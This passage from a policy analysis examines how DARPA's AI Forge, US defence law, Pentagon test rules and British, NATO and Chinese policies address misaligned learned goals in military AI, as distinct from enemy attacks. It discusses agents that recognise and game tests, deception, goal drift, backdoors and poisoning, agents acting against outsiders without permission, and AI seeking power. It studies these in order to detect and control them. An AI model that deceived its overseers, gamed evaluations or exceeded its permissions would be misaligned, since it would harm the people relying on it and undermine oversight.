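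The method supplies a standard to measure against when experts disagree, which a search for misaligned goals often lacks. For the stockpiling planner, testers could choose one trusted logistics officer and measure how far the planner departs from that officer's priorities. A persistent gap in one direction would suggest that the planner has a different aim.

Whether the score exposed a hidden aim would depend on the scenarios. Suppose, to simplify, that the score is the share of choices on which the algorithm and a medic agree. The medic always treats the worst-hurt casualty first, and in 45 of 50 two-casualty scenarios that person is also the nearest. An algorithm that has learned to go to the nearest casualty scores 90 percent. One that assesses wounds but misjudges six cases scores 88 percent, so it looks slightly worse aligned. In a battle where the nearest casualty is the worst hurt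 only half the time, the first algorithm would agree with the medic in 50 percent of cases and the second in about 88 percent.

The program compares attributes in a subtler way than this, but it can only compare attributes that someone has listed. If "prefers whoever is closest" isn't on the list, an algorithm with that preference may look like it is concerned with severity.

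## What defence laws, test rules and research programs require

The US government has started a research program that covers misaligned goals in military AI. In June 2026 DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, launched AI Forge with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It aims partly to contain AI agents whose learned goals differ from what their operators intend. But DARPA put that work under "AI control" and kept "adversarial robustness" for enemy attacks. American defence law and test rules mostly deal with attackers, or with unintended behaviour in general, and don't mention learned goals.

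### Where AI Forge came from

The program's three headings, interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, come from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a DARPA program on those subjects. In January 2026, eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies met at a workshop. The problems they agreed on went into the program's guide for universities, DARPA's *AI Forge*, which lists 15 research challenges, five under each heading. DARPA promised in its launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), to revisit the list every six months.

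DARPA doesn't identify who at the workshop wanted work on learned goals. The agencies may have raised it because they were about to give AI agents more to do. Or the companies may have raised it because they were already finding faulty learned goals in their own models, in which case its place on the list is weaker evidence of military demand.

DARPA justifies the program by arguing that these problems have no immediate commercial payoff, so industry leaves them underfunded. This argument is plausible for agents that must handle several levels of classified material, or for the evidence a certifying officer needs. It is less convincing for misaligned goals, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already studying them in their own products.

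DARPA and NSF both expect the research to help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster, and DARPA did not present the program as a way to slow the Pentagon's push for speed.

### Learned goals under "AI control"

For each challenge under control and robustness, the guide describes what the researchers should expect to go wrong:

| Heading | Aim of the challenge | Expected cause of trouble |
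|---|---|---|
| Control | Models that follow operators' intent and ask when unsure | Training that rewards the wrong thing, or goals that don't carry over to new situations |
| Control | A full record of where a system's parts came from | Flawed data or code, some of it produced by other AI systems |
| Control | Containment of AI agents | Learned goals that diverge from operators' intent, and other unpredictable behaviour |
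| Control | Correction of an agent while it is working | Any departure from operators' intent |
| Control | Tests that predict performance in service | Agents that recognise tests, deception and goal drift |
| Robustness | Models that withstand corrupted training data | Poisoning and backdoors |
| Robustness | Defence during long interactions | Opponents who probe a system and adapt, including AI opponents |
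| Robustness | Groups of agents that keep cooperating properly | Agents or messages that an adversary has subverted |
| Robustness | Safe learning while in service | An adversary who feeds the system bad data |
| Robustness | Credible measures of robustness | Adaptive attack |

Three of the control challenges refer explicitly to faults in a system's goals. The challenge on records comes close, with a warning that misalignment can spread when one AI system writes another's training data. The robustness challenges contain no mention of faulty goals.

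#### Two definitions

In the first control challenge, DARPA calls many AI failures "failures of intent" and gives two causes. The first is goal misspecification, in which the reward or training objective doesn't capture what people want, which is how specification gaming begins. The second is goal misgeneralization, in which a learned capability works in training but "fails catastrophically" in a new situation.

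In CoinRun, the player kept its skills and used them to run to the wrong place, which DARPA's definition doesn't describe. The definition better fits the same player when a change of contrast made it lose its skills. A team could read the definition literally, teach the road-driving robot to cope with fog, and claim progress on goal misgeneralization even though the robot still drove past casualties. The phrase "failures of intent" suggests that DARPA meant goal misgeneralization in the usual sense, but reviewers will have to hold applicants to that meaning.

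DARPA also uses "control" more broadly than Banerjee and Aarne, who limit it to watching a model and blocking harmful actions. DARPA applies the term to any technique for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which includes both restraining a model with a bad goal and training a model not to acquire one. A total of the money spent on "control" therefore won't show how much went to each.

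#### Distrust without an intruder

The containment challenge is the best evidence in the guide that security thinking can extend to misaligned goals. DARPA applies zero trust to AI agents. Under this network security principle, a system treats no user or device as safe merely because it is already inside the network. The guide's main reason for distrusting agents is "internal misalignment, where the agent's learned goals diverge from operator intent".

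Network defenders developed that habit because intruders steal passwords and employees sometimes betray their employers. Here a defence agency uses it to plan for a system that goes wrong by itself. So at least some defence officials have extended their planning from enemy deception to goals that a system learns.

But this challenge aims to limit the damage an agent can do, not to find its goal. Even if researchers fully succeeded, an agent that had learned to seek good scores could work within its limits for years without anyone discovering its goal. Success might even make people less interested in finding out, as it might for a security officer who blocks every unnecessary connection.

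#### Tests for deception and goal drift

DARPA's evaluation challenge includes a search for misaligned goals. DARPA wants "structured red-teaming to probe for deception and goal drift". It says today's benchmarks don't predict how an agent will perform in the real world, and that capable agents can game them once they learn they are being tested. It asks for realistic test settings that change as the systems improve, and for estimates of rare but catastrophic failures instead of average performance.

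This is the only place in the guide where DARPA asks a red team to look for something other than a way for an enemy to get in. The request also covers two of the main difficulties in finding misaligned goals, evaluation awareness and rarity. It resembles the provocation tests that Apollo Research and its co-authors proposed in their memo on models as insiders.

"Goal drift" usually means that an agent's aim shifts during a long task. A tester could look for it by comparing the agent's behaviour on day 100 with its behaviour on day one. That comparison would miss the generator-hunting drone, which has had the same wrong aim since training. To catch it, testers would have to compare its behaviour with what its operators wanted.

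#### Explaining a goal once someone suspects it

Some of the interpretability research would help after a red team had noticed odd behaviour. DARPA wants operators to be able to trace how an agent forms goals, plans, uses tools and updates its memory. When a monitor detects a deviation from intended behaviour, the tools should produce testable hypotheses about its origin, perhaps tracing it to a particular training process. This would fill a gap in the Hugging Face investigation, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

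Another challenge for researchers is to find the root cause of failures that appear only after a long series of steps, without access to the model's internals. This matches the position of a defence ministry that can query a supplier's model but can't inspect it. It would also apply to the stockpiling planner, whose orders each look reasonable on their own.

DARPA also wants to automate explanation, because experts can't examine every model by hand. It warns that automation may produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that people trust too much. The Hugging Face investigators ran the same risk when they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis.

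### The robustness half of the guide

DARPA defines adversarial robustness as a system's ability to keep its integrity and performance "under deliberate attack from a thinking adversary". Two of the challenges under this heading might still help find faults that no adversary caused.

DARPA accepts that nobody can guarantee the integrity of data collected from the whole internet, so it wants models that withstand some poisoning. It also wants tests of behaviour sensitive enough to detect a backdoor's effects when the poisoned data can't be found. Such tests don't depend on how a behaviour arose. If a model treats soldiers wearing a certain patch as civilians, a test could flag this whether an enemy poisoned the data or the training photographs happened to show that patch mostly on civilians.

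The challenge on cooperation between agents is harder to judge. DARPA wants groups of agents that can work together even when some are untrustworthy, and defences that detect and isolate agents an adversary has subverted. In the Hugging Face attack, no adversary had subverted any of the agents, and more than half of them joined in, so a defence that looks for the few agents behaving differently from the rest might have isolated the ones that stayed out.

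Other parts of this research could let a misaligned goal through. DARPA wants some systems to keep learning in service and says the benefits outweigh the risks. It therefore asks for ways to distinguish "benign distribution shift", an innocent change in conditions, from data that an adversary has injected. Suppose the supply planner learns every week from the latest orders, and months of real shortages in a hard winter teach it that large stocks are always good. A filter working as intended would classify the winter's data as benign, so it would not stop the planner from learning the wrong goal.

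For defence during long interactions, DARPA wants researchers to model an opponent's knowledge, objectives and strategies, including those of an AI opponent that can launch thousands of probes a second. Robustness researchers will therefore study the attacker's objectives but not those of the system being defended. The measurement challenge is meant to inform certification and deployment decisions with evidence of how systems perform under adaptive attack. The generator drone could earn a good certificate on that basis as long as none of the attacks in the test moved a generator.

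### The revised challenges of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the program's website, which the company GovSignals operates, showed a second list of challenges. It also gave CAISI a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to GovSignals, the 15 challenges had become nine, under four headings:

| Heading | Challenges in the second cycle |
|---|---|
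| Interpretability | Predict emerging failure; establish causal accountability |
| Control | Enforce authorized bounds; verify steerability as objectives and conditions change; control autonomous R&D and experimentation |
| Adversarial robustness | Preserve mission integrity against adaptive adversaries; sustain secure and available AI through compromise and disruption |
| Assurance | Verify scientific outputs that exceed human expertise; maintain defensible mission assurance over time |

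No title mentions a learned goal, misalignment or deception. The "objectives" in the second control challenge are the mission's objectives, which commanders change, as the question beside the heading shows. The titles are poor evidence that DARPA had lost interest in the subject, because none of the June titles mentioned misaligned goals either, although the text under them did.

The new control challenge on autonomous research is relevant if it covers AI systems that help build other AI systems. Banerjee and Aarne, like CNAS, worried that a model with a faulty goal might pass it on to the systems it helps build.

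Robustness still concerns adversaries, although disruption can also have other causes. In June, mission assurance was part of control, alongside red-teaming for deception. It now has its own heading, which covers continued trust in a system "for a particular mission as conditions change". That is close to the approach of the former intelligence official who wanted to judge models by fitness for a mission, and it could be satisfied without anyone asking what goals the model is pursuing.

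### Money and awards

In an October 2026 press release, reproduced in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, the Pentagon put AI Forge at $40 million. The passage on AI Forge doesn't give the number of years or divide the money between the headings. The release lists AI Forge among joint interests with NSF, beside a separate $200 million commitment for remotely programmable laboratories.

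AI Forge projects are small and short. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (Marge, 2026), the program manager's message to universities, describes awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more for up to a year. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* puts the first cycle's cap at $1.5 million, including overhead. Applicants list their computing needs separately, so a project's full value may be higher.

At $1.5 million each, $40 million would pay for about 26 projects. If the money were spread evenly across the June list, the four control challenges that mention learned goals or misalignment would receive about $10.7 million in total, and the five robustness challenges about $13.3 million. This is only an illustration, since reviewers will choose proposals on quality, and a team working on containment might never study learned goals.

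Even on that favourable assumption, robustness gets more money, because DARPA also funds it elsewhere. The three known SABER contracts total $12.6 million, all for attacks on battlefield AI, and the Pentagon asked for $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 alone. The gap would be larger if anyone could count classified red-team work and the armed forces' ordinary spending on resistance to jamming and decoys. However, the comparison overstates robustness's lead in one way, because AI companies themselves pay for much of the research on misaligned goals.

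By late August 2026, 129 institutions had joined the program. According to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, the first cycle had closed to applicants, with no active projects or published outcomes listed. So far, the program shows only what defence agencies wanted to study.

Several rules will affect what the projects can find out:

- Each university may submit one abstract per cycle, on one challenge under one heading. A university with good groups in both robustness and control has to choose. A project to test whether backdoor detectors also find unplanted goals would have to present itself as one or the other.
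- Only US universities and military academies can lead a project, and federally funded research centres can't take part at all. That excludes the Software Engineering Institute, which studied how backdoors appear inside models for TrojAI. A university may bring in outside partners with approval.
- Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, a condition that DARPA announced in its first request for information.
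- Teams have 12 months, after which they demonstrate their results to the program's governing council. IARPA's backdoor program ran for about six years, and its detectors still did badly on unreliable triggers.
- Results should appear under permissive open-source licences.

The licensing rule may matter as much as the money, because a developer could use a university's method for detecting deception directly in its own tests, whereas much of SABER's work may stay secret. A note above Marge's letter on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers use, welcomed the program as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military applications.

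### The defence authorization act for 2026

Congress sets policy for the Pentagon each year in a defence authorization act. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, contains several provisions on AI. Those with the firmest duties are about attackers:

| Section | What Congress required | Date set | Attackers? | Learned goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A department-wide policy for securing AI | June 2026 | Yes | No |
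| 1513 | Security standards for AI that contractors supply | Progress report in June 2026 | Yes | No |
| 1533 | A team to assess AI models, and a common framework for doing so | Team by June 2026, framework by June 2027 | Only as part of security | No |
| 1535 | A steering committee on advanced AI | Committee by April 2026, report by January 2027 | As rivals in developing AI | Not by name |

Section 1512 requires the policy to protect AI systems against threats such as tampering, prompt injection, jailbreaks, model theft and attacks through suppliers. Congress also asked for testing, auditing and monitoring, but tied them to resilience against corruption and unauthorised manipulation. An office could meet these requirements without detecting that the medical chatbot had come to agree with its users, because nobody had manipulated it.

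Section 1513 covers the companies that build AI for the Pentagon. The risks it lists include data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats. The insiders are people, such as an engineer who might copy a model's parameters. Apollo Research's memo would have counted the model itself as a possible insider, but Congress didn't do so.

The assessment framework under section 1533 is more open. It must cover performance, testing, security and ethical use, and a test that tries to provoke a model into misusing its access could fit under several of these. But the law doesn't require such a test, so the few officials who write the framework will decide whether the Pentagon looks for misaligned goals in this way. They also work under the January 2026 strategy and its order to remove "blockers" in testing.

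Misaligned goals fit most naturally under Section 1535. Its committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has to consider AI systems more advanced than any that exist, the risks they bring and how the department should govern them. It also studies how far rival countries have come. The committee could hardly avoid considering whether an advanced system might pursue aims of its own, but it advises on policy and doesn't test anything.

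The act also addresses testing standards for the intelligence agencies' AI in section 6603. Those standards could cover learned goals if their writers include them.

A bipartisan Senate bill would go further with commercial models already in service. It would have the secretary of defense set new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Reports from suppliers would be most useful for faults that the developer sees first, such as the problems OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra, which a military customer could hardly have found sooner on its own.

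### The Pentagon's test rules

The Pentagon's main rule for weapons that select and engage targets is Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023. It explicitly requires robustness, and developers must show that these weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures.

The directive defines failure more broadly, as a system not performing as its designers intended. Its open-ended list of possible causes includes enemy cyberattacks, jamming, spoofing and decoys, but also human error, malfunctions, software errors and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Under this definition, a drone that flies past a launcher to hit a generator has failed, even if no enemy was trying to fool it.

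The directive covers the effects of a misaligned goal without requiring anyone to look for the goal itself. This can be enough to catch the problem. Testers who place generators at varying distances will see the drone miss and send it back, even if they don't know what it learned. But the drone will pass if the test sites copy the training sites. The directive also requires new tests when a system changes through machine learning, which would help if a weapon acquired a misaligned goal in service.

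The directive applies to weapons, so it doesn't cover a planning assistant or a chatbot for medics, though the Pentagon's 2020 AI ethics principles still do. One of them, "governable", calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or switch off systems that show unintended behaviour. This is the closest that general Pentagon policy comes to addressing misaligned goals. But it works only after the behaviour has appeared, and the stockpiling planner might never do anything that looked unintended enough for someone to switch it off.

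### What the Army is asking for

Requests to industry show what the armed forces want to buy. Under Project Griffin, the Army plans to build AI agents that read data from sensors across its networks and automatically take defensive action against intruders. Lawrence (2026), in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*, quotes an official who worried that the agents might be vulnerable themselves: "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed."

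This is a good one-sentence argument for robustness. But in UK AISI's cyber exercises, agents that nobody had attacked also acted against outsiders without permission. An Army agent that did the same might trace an intruder to a hospital's server and shut the server down. The official spoke of adversaries when he explained what could go wrong, but that doesn't prove the Army ignores this danger, which may appear in requirements that are not public.

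In another request, called ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army seeks agents that need minimal human oversight. This counts against the idea that a force afraid of deception will naturally want to know what goals its agents are pursuing. A human who approves each step would notice at least some effects of a wrong goal, and the Army wants to reduce that oversight. But a force that watches its agents less has a greater need to establish beforehand what they will do, and a careful buyer would put the money saved on supervision into testing. The request's purpose alone doesn't show whether the Army will do so.

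### Britain, NATO and China

The British Ministry of Defence set out five ethical principles for AI in 2022 and followed them in 2024 with a directive on dependable AI that its staff must apply. The reliability principle requires systems to be secure and perform as expected, with regular reviews as they "learn and evolve over time" or move to new contexts. Another principle requires those responsible for a system to reduce the risk of unexpected harms. These requirements do not mention learned goals, but changes of context expose goal misgeneralization, so a tester who took the reliability principle seriously would have reason to try situations not covered in training. Britain's most direct tests of what models do without an attacker come from UK AISI, a civilian body.

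NATO's 2021 AI strategy set out six principles for responsible use. Like the Pentagon's, its principle of governability calls for being able to detect unintended consequences and switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The strategy also warns that adversaries may interfere with or sabotage the allies' AI, and it treats protection from them as a matter of reliability. NATO, like the Pentagon, therefore treats enemy action and a system's own misbehaviour as separate problems. A 2024 revision called for shared arrangements for testing and evaluating AI across the alliance. These commitments are statements of principle, and member states do most of the buying and testing.

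China's position paper on military AI, submitted to a United Nations meeting in December 2021, urges states to make AI safer, more reliable and more controllable and to keep weapons under human control. It doesn't discuss goals that a system learns by itself. In September 2024, a Chinese national standards committee issued a safety framework for civilian developers that lists among future risks that AI might seek power and try to take control from humans. This is an extreme form of misaligned goal, and the framework describes it without reference to an enemy. How the People's Liberation Army tests its own systems is mostly secret, so the contrast between the two documents may reflect what China publishes more than what its armed forces examine.
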